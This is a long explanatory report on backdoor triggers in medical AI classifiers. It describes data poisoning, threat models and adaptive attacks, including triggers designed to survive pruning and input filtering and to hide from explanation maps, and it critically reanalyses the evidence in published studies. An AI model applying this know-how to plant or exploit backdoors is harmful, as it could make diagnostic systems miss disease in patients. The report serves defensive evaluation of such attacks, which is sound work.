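# Backdoor triggers in medical AI classifiers: whether they remain effective, and the ethics of publishing attack studies

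## What a backdoor in a medical classifier is and how its effect is measured

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a machine-learning model. The model works normally unless its input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, which makes it give an answer the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. For example, in a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "normal", the trigger could be a small mark near the edge of the image and the target class could be "normal". The model would then label a pneumonia patient's X-ray "normal" if it carried the mark, but would classify unmarked X-rays as well as before. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, divide such an attack into two stages. The attacker first poisons the training data, and later adds the trigger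 to the input whose result he wants to change.

Since 2017 security researchers have built backdoored models in the laboratory, first for handwritten digits and road signs, and later for medical images and electrical recordings of the heart (electrocardiograms, or ECGs) and brain (electroencephalograms, or EEGs). Most of these are feasibility studies, which show that an attack can work under stated conditions, usually not against a product in use. They are also dual-use research, because a result that helps a developer protect a model may help someone else attack one. How much good or harm publication does depends on how well the attacks work outside the laboratory, which is hard to judge without knowing what the experiments measured.

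### From a scan to a diagnosis

The classifiers in these studies are mostly deep neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters called weights. An X-ray enters the network as a grid of pixel brightnesses, and a heart or brain recording enters as a table of voltages with a row for each channel and a column for each moment. *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses, among other data, 56-channel EEG recordings that each last 1.3 seconds and are sampled 128 times a second. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer outputs a probability for each class.

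A classifier's answer is usually the class it rates most probable. For screening, developers may instead set a probability threshold. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) set the threshold so that the model found 95% of the pneumonia cases in each test set, which also produced many false alarms.

To train the network, the developer collects examples with known answers and chooses a loss function, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. An algorithm then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the total loss over all the examples. Nobody writes a rule for what pneumonia looks like, so the network can learn any pattern in the data that lowers the loss, whether or not it has anything to do with disease.

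Medical developers often start with a pre-trained model, which somebody else has trained on a large dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset of their own. Zech and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned a network of just under seven million parameters on chest X-rays, starting with weights from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. This saves time and helps when medical data are scarce, but developers may not know the history of the weights they start with.

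### How the hidden behaviour gets into the weights

The field goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). NIST (2025), the US government's standards institute, credits Gu and colleagues with the first backdoor poisoning attack, though other groups published related work in the same year. *BadNets* first attacked a network that recognises handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the corner of the image, or a small pattern of bright pixels, as the trigger. The backdoored networks' error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a normally trained network, and in some cases lower. In one version, the attack aimed to make the network read each triggered digit as the next digit up, and it succeeded on more than 99% of triggered images.

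They then backdoored networks that classify US road signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as one of the triggers. The networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. One network also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck to it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

The mechanism needs no exotic mathematics. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2022), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the training objective as a sum of two parts. In the common case, where every poisoned example carries the target class as its label, it reads:

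$$\min_{\theta}\;\left[\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)\;+\;\sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\,t\big)\;\right]$$

Here θ is the weights, f the network and L the loss. The first sum runs over n clean examples, each an input x with its true label y. The second runs over m poisoned examples, each an input containing the trigger, with the target class t as its label. The poisoning rate is m divided by n + m, the share of the training set that the attacker has added or altered. Not all papers compute it this way. Meng and colleagues divided m by n, so their 10% corresponds to about 9% of the combined set.

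Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total of the two sums, which is lowest when the network diagnoses unmarked scans correctly and answers "normal" to marked ones. A network that ignored the trigger would do badly on the second sum, because diseased lungs with a mark in the corner are labelled "normal", and one that answered "normal" to everything would do badly on the first. The trigger is also easy to learn, because in these experiments it hardly varied and always came with the same label, whereas disease looks different in every patient. Since m is usually small and a large network has spare capacity, learning the extra rule reduces accuracy on clean cases only slightly.

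Gu and colleagues suggest thinking of a backdoored network as two networks, one that classifies the input and one that detects the trigger and overrides the first. Training combines both in one set of weights. They found first-layer filters in their digit networks that served only to recognise the trigger, and groups of neurons in their road-sign network that became active only when the trigger was present.

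If the attacker controls only the data, the developer still trains the model as usual. What the attacker alters varies between attacks. In clean-label attacks, the altered examples keep their correct labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, study the reverse, an attack on a standard set of small photographs that changes 3% of the labels and none of the images, so a person inspecting the images would find nothing wrong.

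### Similar failures with other causes

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that an honestly trained model misclassifies it. The attacker does not interfere with training but exploits a weakness the model already has, so Gu and colleagues class such inputs as bugs in non-malicious models. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, built an adversarial attack and a backdoor attack from the same tool, a filter that slightly distorts an EEG recording. For the adversarial attack, they adjusted the filter against a trained model until the model's accuracy fell to chance. For the backdoor, they generated a filter at random, and it worked because the training set contained poisoned examples.

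*Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* notes that attackers can craft universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a network when added to any sample. An observer who sees only the wrong answers cannot tell such a pattern from a backdoor trigger, but testing it on a model that never had a backdoor distinguishes the two.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Some attackers use it to plant a backdoor, while others only want to make the model worse. NIST calls the second kind availability poisoning and notes that the usual performance figures tend to reveal it, because overall accuracy drops. Gu and colleagues make the same point about an earlier attack on jointly trained models, in which poisoning 10% of the data led the model to misclassify one class 99% of the time. Testing the model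 on a validation set, a batch of cases held back from training, would have exposed those errors. A backdoored model passes that test because the validation set contains no triggers.

The accidental shortcut is harder to separate from a backdoor. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines it as a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no causal link to the disease. Zech and colleagues found a clear case when they trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health. A network could identify which system an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Ranking patients by hospital alone scored 0.861 on a scale where 0.5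 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pneumonia network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two systems but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a sharper fall: models lost half their predictive performance on radiographs from other hospitals. Other known shortcuts include chest drains, surgical skin markings and the make of the scanner, according to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025).

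A network's attention to a shortcut can persist after fine-tuning. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) identified a component of a pre-trained image network that focused on text in the corner instead of the lungs in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. After they fine-tuned every layer, the effect remained in 121 of those 123 images. Yet when they switched the component off, predictions changed no more often on the affected images than on the rest. They conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information, but their experiment does not rule out the possibility that the text has little influence on the diagnosis.

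A shortcut, such as a corner marker that raises the odds of "pneumonia", and a backdoor, such as a corner patch that produces "normal", work in much the same way inside a network. NIST cites research showing that backdoors are indistinguishable from natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. But someone chose the backdoor's pattern and the answer it produces, and can decide when to use them. Testing at another hospital often exposes a shortcut, but it will expose a backdoor only if the trigger happens to appear there.

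### Where an attacker can get in

A threat model is a statement of what researchers assume the attacker and defender know, can access and want. In the literature, the three main points of entry to a medical classifier are the training data, a downloaded model and an outsourced training service.

An attacker can tamper with training data while collecting, labelling or processing it, or publish a poisoned dataset for others to use. Meng and colleagues thought in 2020 that EEG data was especially vulnerable because users seldom look at the raw signals and could not easily tell by eye whether a recording was valid.

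When a backdoor comes with a pretrained model, it is already in the weights that the developer downloads from an online repository. The developer checks the model's accuracy, finds it good and fine-tunes the model for their own task. Only an experiment can show whether the backdoor remains after fine-tuning.

An outsourced training service is a company that receives a developer's data and network design and returns finished weights. Gu and colleagues assume that the developer does not fully trust the service, holds back some test cases, and accepts the model only if it reaches an agreed accuracy on them. A malicious service can meet that condition and still deliver a model with a backdoor. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, adds malicious code in the training software as another way to insert a backdoor.

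How the backdoor was introduced determines what a defender can examine. A developer who trained on poisoned data still has that data and can search it. Someone who bought or downloaded the model may have only its weights, or only its outputs if the supplier runs it on its own servers. In each case, the attacker must also get the trigger into a scan or recording later. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. NIST also considers poisoning attacks in general difficult to mount in the real world.

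### What a success rate counts

An attacker wants the model to behave well on ordinary inputs and to obey the trigger, so studies report a figure for each. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, untriggered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs, not truly of the target class, that the model assigns to that class. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) gives both in compact form:

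$$\text{clean accuracy}=P\big[\hat{y}(x)=y\big]\qquad\quad \text{attack success rate}=P\big[\hat{y}(T(x))=t\;\big|\;y\neq t\big]$$

Here ŷ is the model's answer, and T(x) is the input x with the trigger added. The condition y ≠ t restricts the count to inputs outside the target class. Guo and colleagues and both EEG studies include this condition, but the formula in a recent survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), omits it.

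Including healthy scans in the success rate can matter a great deal in medicine, because most patients in a screening programme are healthy and "normal" is the obvious class for an attacker to target. In an invented example, a hospital has 10,000 scans, of which 500 show disease. Its model detects 450 of the 500 and correctly clears 90% of the 9,500 healthy scans. If an attacker adds a mark that has no effect, the model still answers "normal" on 8,550 healthy scans and on the 50 diseased scans that it misses. The attack's apparent success rate is therefore 86% across all scans, but only 10% across the diseased ones.

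That remaining 10% is the baseline success rate, the share of triggered inputs that a model without a backdoor assigns to the target class. It is seldom zero, because some of a model's ordinary mistakes fall into the target class and the trigger may also disturb the input enough to confuse a clean model. Dey and Islam, who trained models on correct labels to measure this baseline, found that it was 0.1% for trucks classified as deer and 6.1% for dogs classified as cats. Success rates for the two pairs can't be compared without these baselines. The baseline can be much higher with medical signals. In one of the 2020 EEG experiments, a network trained without poisoned examples assigned 28% of triggered inputs to the target class.

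Readers therefore need the baseline as well as the success rate to judge how much the backdoor contributed. A 90% success rate is strong evidence of a backdoor if the baseline is 2%, but if the baseline is 80%, it mostly shows that the trigger spoils the signal or that the model was already poor.

### Four meanings of "effective"

When researchers call a backdoor attack effective, they may mean that an attacker can implant the backdoor, that the trigger activates it, that it survives defences and changes of setting, or that it harms a patient.

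A training run is evidence that an attacker can implant a backdoor if the model learns to link the trigger to the target class without losing accuracy on clean images. How reliably a given trigger activates the backdoor has to be measured separately. Dey and Islam reran a published attack that used a small corner patch as the trigger. Their model matched the published clean accuracy almost exactly, at 89.9%, but the trigger worked on 32.4% of the images, compared with 99.9% in the original report. This was a single run, but the difference could not be seen from clean accuracy.

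A backdoor survives if its success rate stays well above the baseline after fine-tuning, input filtering, a move to another hospital's machines, or pruning, which removes the parts of the network that contribute least. Such a result applies only to the defences the researchers tested. It also depends on whether they used an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence.

Gu and colleagues ran an early test of this kind by retraining their backdoored US road-sign network on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. A network retrained from a US network without the backdoor also lost some accuracy on triggered signs, falling from 72.7% to 70.2%, so the backdoor caused most but not all of the 13-point drop. The backdoor had survived in weakened form, and the network still classified most triggered signs correctly. Accuracy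 on triggered signs fell to 45.1% only after the researchers deliberately strengthened the backdoor, and accuracy on clean signs then fell too, to 68.3%.

An attack's success rate does not measure harm to patients. For harm to occur, someone must get the trigger into a real patient's scan, the wrong answer must influence a decision, and doctors and further tests must fail to correct it in time. A success rate can give an upper range for the number of wrong answers, as the invented hospital illustrates.

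Suppose an attacker adds the trigger to the scans of 20 of the 500 diseased patients. Without the attack, the model would have found 18 of them. If the trigger succeeds 95% of the time, the model misses 19, about 17 more than without the attack. All figures in the table are illustrative.

| | No attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| Marked patients whose disease the model finds (of 20) | 18 | about 1 |
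| Diseased patients the model finds, whole hospital (of 500) | 450 | about 433 |
| Sensitivity (share of diseased patients found) | 90% | about 86.6% |
| Accuracy over all 10,000 scans | 90.0% | about 89.8% |

The model has become nearly useless for the 20 marked patients. Across the whole hospital, however, sensitivity has fallen by only 3.4 percentage points and accuracy by less than a fifth of a point. An auditor who compared the 433 cases detected out of 500 with the previous year's 450 out of 500 would find a gap that chance alone produces about one time in ten. The auditor would also need the true diagnosis of all 500 patients, including those the model had cleared.

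Real audits often have fewer cases. The Indiana images that Zech and colleagues used included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so they estimated the model's sensitivity there at 97.4% with a 95% confidence interval from 86.5% to 99.9%. A fall of three or four points would be too small to detect with an interval that wide. An audit that reruns the hospital's original test images would show no fall, because none of them carries the mark.

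## The 2020 study of face images, brain scans and heart signals

Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks against Transfer Learning with Pre-trained Deep Learning Models*, examined what happens when an attacker tampers with a pre-trained model that other people download and adapt. The researchers, based at Monash University, the University of Melbourne and the Australian science agency CSIRO, put backdoors into classifiers for faces, heartbeats and brain scans. They asked whether the attack works on real images and bioelectric signals (electrical recordings from the body), withstands defences and is easy to launch. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2022) published a peer-reviewed version under the same title in *IEEE Transactions on Services Computing*, and its abstract repeats the preprint's main figures.

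According to *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), an earlier paper on backdoors in pre-trained models, few organisations have the computing power or labelled data to train a powerful model. It was unclear at the time whether backdoors posed a real threat to systems built from downloaded models.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Wang and colleagues call the downloaded model the Teacher and the adapted version the Student. The user copies the Teacher's first layers, freezes their weights, and trains the remaining layers on local data. In a heart classifier, the frozen layers would turn a heartbeat into features, and the later layers would turn those features into a diagnosis.

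The threat model has two types of adversary. A Type I adversary alters the Teacher before the user downloads it. This attacker knows the Teacher's structure and weights and which layers the user will freeze, but can only send queries to the finished Student. A Type II adversary also has access to the fine-tuning and can change the Student's weights. That would require access to systems at the hospital or its supplier, whereas a Type I adversary needs only a public platform that does not vet its models properly.

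Neither adversary has the original training or test data. The researchers consider this realistic for medicine, where labelled data are hard to obtain, but they assume the attacker can find related public data.

One experiment varied how much the attacker changed the weights. Altering only the feature-extracting layers worked better than also altering the final classifier. With small changes, the success rate was above 80% for the feature-extracting layers alone and above 40% for both. Access to the user's own training therefore gave the attacker no advantage in this test.

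Whether the backdoor survives depends largely on the assumption that some layers stay frozen. Fine-tuning cannot overwrite a backdoor in layers it leaves unchanged, but retraining every layer might. The researchers describe the developer at risk as one who uses the tampered weights without fine-tuning them on large-scale data.

### The faces, heartbeats and scans

For the face images, the researchers downloaded VGG16, a well-known image network, from a model-sharing website. They used the VGG-FACE collection as its original data and the Labeled Faces in the Wild collection as external data.

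The heart signals came from the MIT/BIH arrhythmia database, the standard test set for programs that classify heartbeats. The database holds 48 half-hour recordings from 47 patients, made between 1975 and 1979 (Jun, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018, *ECG arrhythmia classification using a 2-D convolutional neural network*). Wang and colleagues used 44 of the recordings and attacked two networks, one that reads the signal as a series of voltages (1D) and one that reads it in two-dimensional form (2D).

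The training protocol they describe is established. *1D Convolutional Neural Networks and Applications* (2019), a survey, traces it to a method that trains a separate small network for each patient. *Real-Time Patient-Specific ECG Classification by 1D Self-Operational Neural Networks* (2021) gives the details. The network learns from 245 beats drawn from a common pool and from the first five minutes of the patient's own recording, then is tested on the rest of that recording. The test beats come from the same person, machine and half-hour as some of the training beats, so a good score under this protocol does not show how well the classifier would do on a new patient.

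The number of beats also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The survey counts 83,648 test beats for the original method, but they come from only 44 recordings, and some kinds of beat are much rarer than others. In Jun and colleagues' table, all 106 ventricular escape beats (late beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart) come from a single recording, so an attack that got every one of them labeled "normal" would have succeeded on only one person.

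Wang and colleagues illustrate their attack with a ventricular escape beat and a paced beat (one set off by a pacemaker), both abnormal beats that the tampered model classifies as normal. Other researchers get 44 recordings by leaving out the four that contain paced beats. If Wang and colleagues did the same, the paced beat in their figure is an illustration, not a result from their test data.

The researchers started with 253 magnetic resonance images (MRI) of the brain and expanded the set to 2,065 by augmentation, which means adding altered copies, such as rotated or mirrored versions.

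The study reports success on both the original data and "external" data. The external faces come from a different collection, but the external heartbeats and brain scans are a fifth of the same collections that supplied the training data. They therefore provide little evidence about whether the backdoor would work at another hospital.

### Results without defences

The first experiments included no defence. The researchers counted how often the medical models classified inputs with a true diagnosis of disease as normal when those inputs contained the trigger.

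| Model | Attack success rate, original data | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats, 1D network | 91.3% | 90.8% |
| Heartbeats, 2D network | 94.7% | 78.2% |
| Brain MRI | 93.2% | 76.1% |
| Faces | 96.8% | 74.2% |

On the external data, success was higher still, at 98.4% and 99.8% for the two heartbeat models and 100% for faces.

According to the abstract, the attacked models maintain "98.4% and 97.2% classification accuracy as genuine model" on clean images and signals. These percentages compare the tampered model with the genuine one. Each is 100 minus the accuracy lost, which was 1.6 for faces and 2.8 for the 2D heartbeat network. The share of heartbeats classified correctly was 19 points lower than the abstract's 97.2% suggests.

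The paper's formula for this loss of accuracy divides by the genuine model's accuracy, but most of the figures in its tables fit plain subtraction. If the losses were calculated by subtraction, the genuine face model was right 75.8% of the time and the genuine 2D heartbeat model 81.0%. The backdoor reduced accuracy only slightly in either case, and someone who downloads a model normally has no genuine copy to compare it with.

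The medical models were not very accurate to begin with. Wang and colleagues describe the systems they attacked as capable of cardiologist-level diagnosis, but their 2D network misreads about one beat in five, which falls short of that. Jun and colleagues reached 99.05% on the same database with a 2D network, although they split the data by beat, so beats from one patient could appear in both the training and test sets. They list an earlier 1D method at 96.4%.

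Low accuracy matters because the researchers report no baseline success rate, so the genuine model may have called some of the "successful" beats normal anyway. By Jun and colleagues' counts, about 70% of the beats in the database are normal, or about 75% once the paced beats are excluded. If Wang and colleagues tested on a similar mix, a program that labelled every beat "normal" would have scored about 75%, only six points below their genuine 2D model. Even a trigger that did nothing would have had a 100% success rate against that program.

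The same assumption gives a maximum for the baseline. The genuine 2D model was wrong on 19% of all beats. If every error was an abnormal beat read as normal, the model already missed about three-quarters of the abnormal beats, and the backdoor would explain only some 20 points of its 94.7% success rate. For the 1D model, which was wrong on about 8% of untouched beats, the maximum is about 30%, so the backdoor must account for at least 60 points. The true baselines are probably well below these maximums, because some errors are normal beats read as abnormal. The calculation also leaves out any confusion that the trigger pattern itself might cause in a clean model, an effect that was large in one of the EEG experiments described earlier. Even so, the 1D heartbeat result is much firmer evidence of a working medical backdoor than the 2D one, despite its lower success rate.

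The problem is small for faces. A face network chooses among many people, so few of its ordinary mistakes will identify someone as the person the attacker picked.

### How much depended on adapting to the defence

The attack is adaptive, meaning that the researchers designed each of its three parts with particular defences in mind. They choose which neurons to tamper with, and retrain the model, in ways meant to withstand pruning and fine-tuning. They generate the trigger to withstand input filtering, in which a second network called an autoencoder reconstructs each input and exposes those that do not look like ordinary data.

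To find out what each part of the attack contributes, the researchers left out one part at a time and compared the result with the full attack. The figures are success rates on the original data for the face network and the 2D heartbeat network.

| Part left out | Defence it was designed for | Faces | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full attack) | | 95.4% | 93.3% |
| Trigger generation | Input filtering | 0% | 45.4% |
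| Retraining | Pruning and fine-tuning | 31.5% | 38.2% |
| Choice of neurons | Pruning and fine-tuning | 48.2% | 45.1% |

On face images, the filter blocked the attack completely unless the attacker had prepared for it, in which case the attack succeeded almost as often as it did with no defence (96.8%). Most of the attack's strength came from the researchers' knowledge of the defence, but the defences they chose are common, so a real attacker could also anticipate them.

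The heartbeat figures are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues suggest that success fell only to 45.4% because noise in heart signals helps to hide the trigger. That may be right, but even if the filter removed the trigger completely, the model would still call some abnormal beats normal through its own errors, and the table would include those errors as successful attacks. The 45.4% may therefore reflect a surviving trigger, ordinary errors or both. Running the genuine model on the same filtered beats would have provided the missing baseline needed to distinguish these explanations.

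The researchers compare the full attack with a weakened version three times, under different defences, and the full attack has the same success rates and the same clean accuracy (74.1% for faces and 77.6% for heartbeats) each time. Pruning a network and filtering its inputs are different operations, and they would not normally give the same accuracy to one decimal place. The most likely explanation is that the researchers measured the full attack once and reused the result in each comparison. If so, the tables still show how an attack performs when it is not prepared for a defence, but they are weaker evidence that the prepared attack reached 95.4% against each defence.

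The study reports no separate result for fine-tuning, although its whole scenario depends on that step. Its one comparison involving fine-tuning also includes pruning, and the researchers attribute the fall in the attack's success to pruning. The study therefore doesn't show whether a backdoor would survive ordinary adaptation to a new task. Gu and colleagues' road-sign experiment addresses that question more directly because it measured the effect separately and found it modest, but it did not use medical data.

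The abstract also does not clearly distinguish between the defences. It reports that the enhanced attack improved success on images by 27.9% to 100% against pruning or retraining, but success on images fell to zero only in a comparison involving input filtering. Against pruning, preparing the attack raised success on the original face images by about 64 points, which is still a large effect.

These comparisons include neither brain MRI nor the 1D heartbeat network. The evidence on defences in medicine therefore comes from one model, the 2D heartbeat network, whose success rate is also the hardest to interpret.

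### What it costs to prune the backdoor away

To prune a network, a defender first removes the neurons that respond least to clean inputs, and stops when accuracy on clean inputs falls below an acceptable level. The useful measure is how much of that accuracy the defender must give up to make the trigger fail.

Wang and colleagues plotted attack success and clean accuracy against the share of neurons removed. Pruning worked well against a simpler version of the attack that lacked the special choice of neurons and the defence-aware retraining. Attack success fell to 10% while accuracy fell by only 5%, a loss most developers would accept.

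With the full attack on face images, the attack's success rate stayed high until the defender had removed more than 86% of the neurons, and by the time it approached zero, accuracy on clean images had dropped below 20%. On heart signals, reducing the success rate from 93.3% to 40% pushed clean accuracy below 40%, about half its starting value. No hospital could use either network at that accuracy, and a sensible defender would have stopped pruning long before, while the backdoor still worked.

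The pruning curve is the study's strongest evidence against a defence because it covers every pruning level a defender could choose. A result at a single level could reflect a cautious or careless choice. The curve does not cover changes to the method, such as ranking neurons differently or fine-tuning the network after pruning.

### The brain scan result

The MRI classifier offers the least evidence of the four models, partly because of how the researchers prepared the images. They report that they augmented the 253 scans and then divided the resulting 2,065 images. Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, call this order a "late split" and class it as a form of data leakage, because altered copies of one scan can be in both the training set and the test set.

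With about eight versions of every scan and a fifth of the images held back at random, almost every held-back image would have another version of the same scan in the training set. Each of the seven or so other versions would have a four-in-five chance of being in that set, and the chance that all of them were held back too is about one in 80,000.

The amount by which such leakage inflates accuracy varies widely. Yagis and colleagues measured the effect of a mistake related to a late split, in which slices of one person's brain end up in both the training and test sets. It raised average accuracy by 29 to 55 percentage points, depending on the dataset. When they gave the patients random labels, so that there was nothing to learn, the networks still scored about 95% with the faulty split and about 50% with a correct one. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* reports a milder effect in a different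 public collection of brain tumour scans, where 79% of the test images had a copy in the training set, usually a mirrored or rotated one. Accuracy fell by between 3.3 and 7.8 points when the researchers kept each patient's images together.

Leakage would affect clean accuracy more than the attack success rate, since the trigger has the same effect whether or not the network has seen the scan before. It would undermine the claim that the backdoored network was otherwise a working classifier. Clean accuracy was a modest 76.1% even with possible leakage, and it could well be lower on scans from new patients.

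A more basic doubt is whether the MRI figures come from an MRI experiment. An earlier version of the preprint has no such experiment. Its third medical model is an EEG network, with an attack success rate of 93.2% and a clean accuracy of 76.1%. The later version reports the same two figures for the MRI network, and the same times for the three stages of the attack (5.6, 3.4 and 48 minutes). Two experiments on such different data are very unlikely to match on all five numbers by chance. The researchers may have left the old row in the table when they changed the data, or the row may have been mislabeled from the start. Until they resolve the discrepancy, the 93.2% is poor evidence about either MRI or EEG models.

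### How easy the attack was, and where it took place

Wang and colleagues measured how easy the attack was mainly by computing time. On a virtual machine with four consumer graphics cards, the three timed stages took a little over half an hour for each heartbeat network and nearly five hours for the face network. They add that the slowest step, generating artificial examples to replace the missing training data, can take from an hour to days for larger models. A single skilled person could manage this much computing in either case.

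An attacker would face other obstacles besides computing time. The researchers did not upload a tampered model to test whether the platform would accept it or anyone would download it. They added the triggers to stored images and recordings, so the study does not show that an attacker could add one to a patient's heart signal before it reaches the classifier. That would require interfering with the electrodes, the recorder or the files.

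The paper opens with the US Food and Drug Administration's decision in April 2018 to allow the sale of a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician's input. The study itself tested only research networks trained on public data, none of which a regulator had cleared or a hospital was using. Its results support the claim that a tampered model can carry a backdoor for heartbeats, most convincingly in the 1D network. They don't show how a commercial system, with its own signal processing, quality checks and alarms, would respond.

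The preprint contains no ethics statement. It also does not mention whether the researchers notified the site that hosted the face model, or any other host of pre-trained models, before they published.

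## Later tests on medical images and brain signals

Wang and colleagues reported no baseline success rate for their 2020 attacks. Later teams have put backdoors into classifiers for chest X-rays, skin lesions, CT scans and EEG recordings, and some measured a baseline.

### Chest X-rays, skin lesions and CT scans

*Explainability Matters* (Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2021) attacked a network that looks for 14 diseases at once in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. *FIBA* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2021), published at a computer vision conference in 2022, used close-up images of skin lesions. *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System* (Yang, Chen and colleagues), presented at the MICCAI medical imaging conference in 2024, used CT scans of people with and without COVID-19.

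| Study | Task and data | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | Clean performance (same network without a backdoor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues | 14 chest diseases; 112,120 X-rays | 40% | 99.9% | AUROC 0.851 (0.846) |
| Feng and colleagues | 8 kinds of skin lesion; 25,331 images | 10% | 99.5% | Accuracy 85.4% (86.2%) |
| Yang and colleagues | COVID-19 or normal; CT scans of 160 cases | Not stated | 98.4% | Accuracy 99.2% (99.8%) |

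AUROC is the ranking score from the earlier pneumonia example. By these figures, all three attacks succeeded almost every time and lowered the model's accuracy by less than one point. Some of the results are less impressive when examined in detail.

In the chest X-ray study, the trigger was a black square of between one and 16 pixels. The label on each poisoned image listed the target disease and none of the other 13, so the attack trained the network to report a false disease and miss real ones. The 99.9% success rate in the table is for a 3 × 3 pixel square, where success means that the network gave the target disease a probability of at least 0.6.

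A control network without a backdoor also passed that mark on 57% of images, though the rate varied widely across four training runs. At a stricter mark of 0.9, the control scored 27% and the backdoored network 99.8%. The backdoor therefore accounts for at least 42 percentage points of the success rate at the lower mark and 73 at the higher one. These rates are the highest each network reached during training, so the control's true baseline after training may be lower.

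Taking the highest figure across training stages matters more for the smallest triggers. A single black pixel also reached 100% success at its best stage, but at another stage the network ranked diseases equally well on images with and without the pixel (0.824 in both cases), which suggests that the trigger had no effect then. An attacker who controls only the data cannot choose when the developer stops training. The 3 × 3 square was more dependable. At the 0.6 mark, its success never fell below 99.4% at a fixed position, or 96.3% when its position varied between images.

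The 40% poisoning rate is a bigger problem for the study's realism. In a collection of this size, the attacker would have to alter tens of thousands of X-rays, and the target disease would then appear in at least 40% of the training labels. A developer who counted the labels would have a strong clue that something was wrong. Nwadike and colleagues report no lower rate. Feng and colleagues partly fill that gap, as they also tried a small white patch on skin images, which succeeded 99.85% of the time at a poisoning rate of 10%.

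The X-ray study also tested how many triggered images a hospital could receive before the classifier's overall score fell noticeably. AUROC stayed at 0.85 when one image in a thousand had the trigger, and was 0.847 when one in a hundred did. It fell clearly, to 0.761, only when one image in ten had the trigger.

### Explanation maps and triggers without a location

Besides the score, radiologists can check which parts of an image most influenced the network's answer. Grad-CAM, a common explanation method, colours those parts. Nwadike and colleagues applied it to an X-ray with and without the trigger, a black square over the breastbone. The colour lay over the lungs in the clean version and over the breastbone in the triggered one. Maps from a middle layer of the network located the square more precisely than maps from the last layer.

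That is useful evidence that an explanation map can expose a small, localised trigger, but the researchers illustrated it with a single X-ray and did not test whether radiologists would notice. They also acknowledge that they did not study triggers placed in areas a doctor would expect the map to highlight.

The skin lesion attack avoids the problem by spreading its trigger over the whole image. Any image can be written as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The outlines of objects depend mostly on phase. Feng and colleagues blended some of the coarse-wave amplitudes of an unrelated photograph into each poisoned image and left the phases alone, so the result looks almost like the original. Grad-CAM maps revealed three other kinds of trigger, but for this attack the backdoored network's maps resembled those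 of a clean one. A normal-looking explanation map is therefore weak evidence that an image has no trigger.

On classification, the spread-out trigger had no advantage in success rate, as all four kinds of trigger compared scored between 99.3% and 99.9%. Success stayed above 99% whichever of the eight diagnoses was the target, including an ordinary mole, the answer that would most harm a patient with melanoma. The study reports no baseline, but a clean network choosing among eight diagnoses could hardly make enough mistakes to account for rates this high.

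Other image tasks were harder to attack. When the network had to outline kidney tumours in CT scans, the trigger made it label 71.4% of tumour pixels as healthy kidney, even though the researchers had poisoned 30% of the training set. Some of that was ordinary error. A rival trigger that barely changed the network's outlines still scored 21.7%, so the error rate without a trigger is probably not far below that. When the network had to find flaws such as glare in endoscope video frames, the success rate was only 16.6% with 20% of the training set poisoned. The high success rates for medical images therefore come from classifiers, which give one answer for a whole image, and may not hold for systems that mark regions.

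The skin study's 10% rate also understates how much data the attacker altered. By this report's definition, the poisoning rate was about 20%, because the researchers added a second batch of altered images, as large as the first, with decoy patterns and correct labels. They did this to make the backdoor respond to only one photograph. In an early version of the attack, amplitudes from other photographs had set it off 83% of the time. The second batch reduced these false activations to 7%.

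### A trigger in the scanner's measurements

In the studies above, the trigger was added to a finished image. But a CT scanner records only how much X-ray beams weaken along many paths through the body, and a computer reconstructs each slice from those measurements. An intruder inside the scanner would have access only to the measurements, and a mark added to them spreads through the slice during reconstruction.

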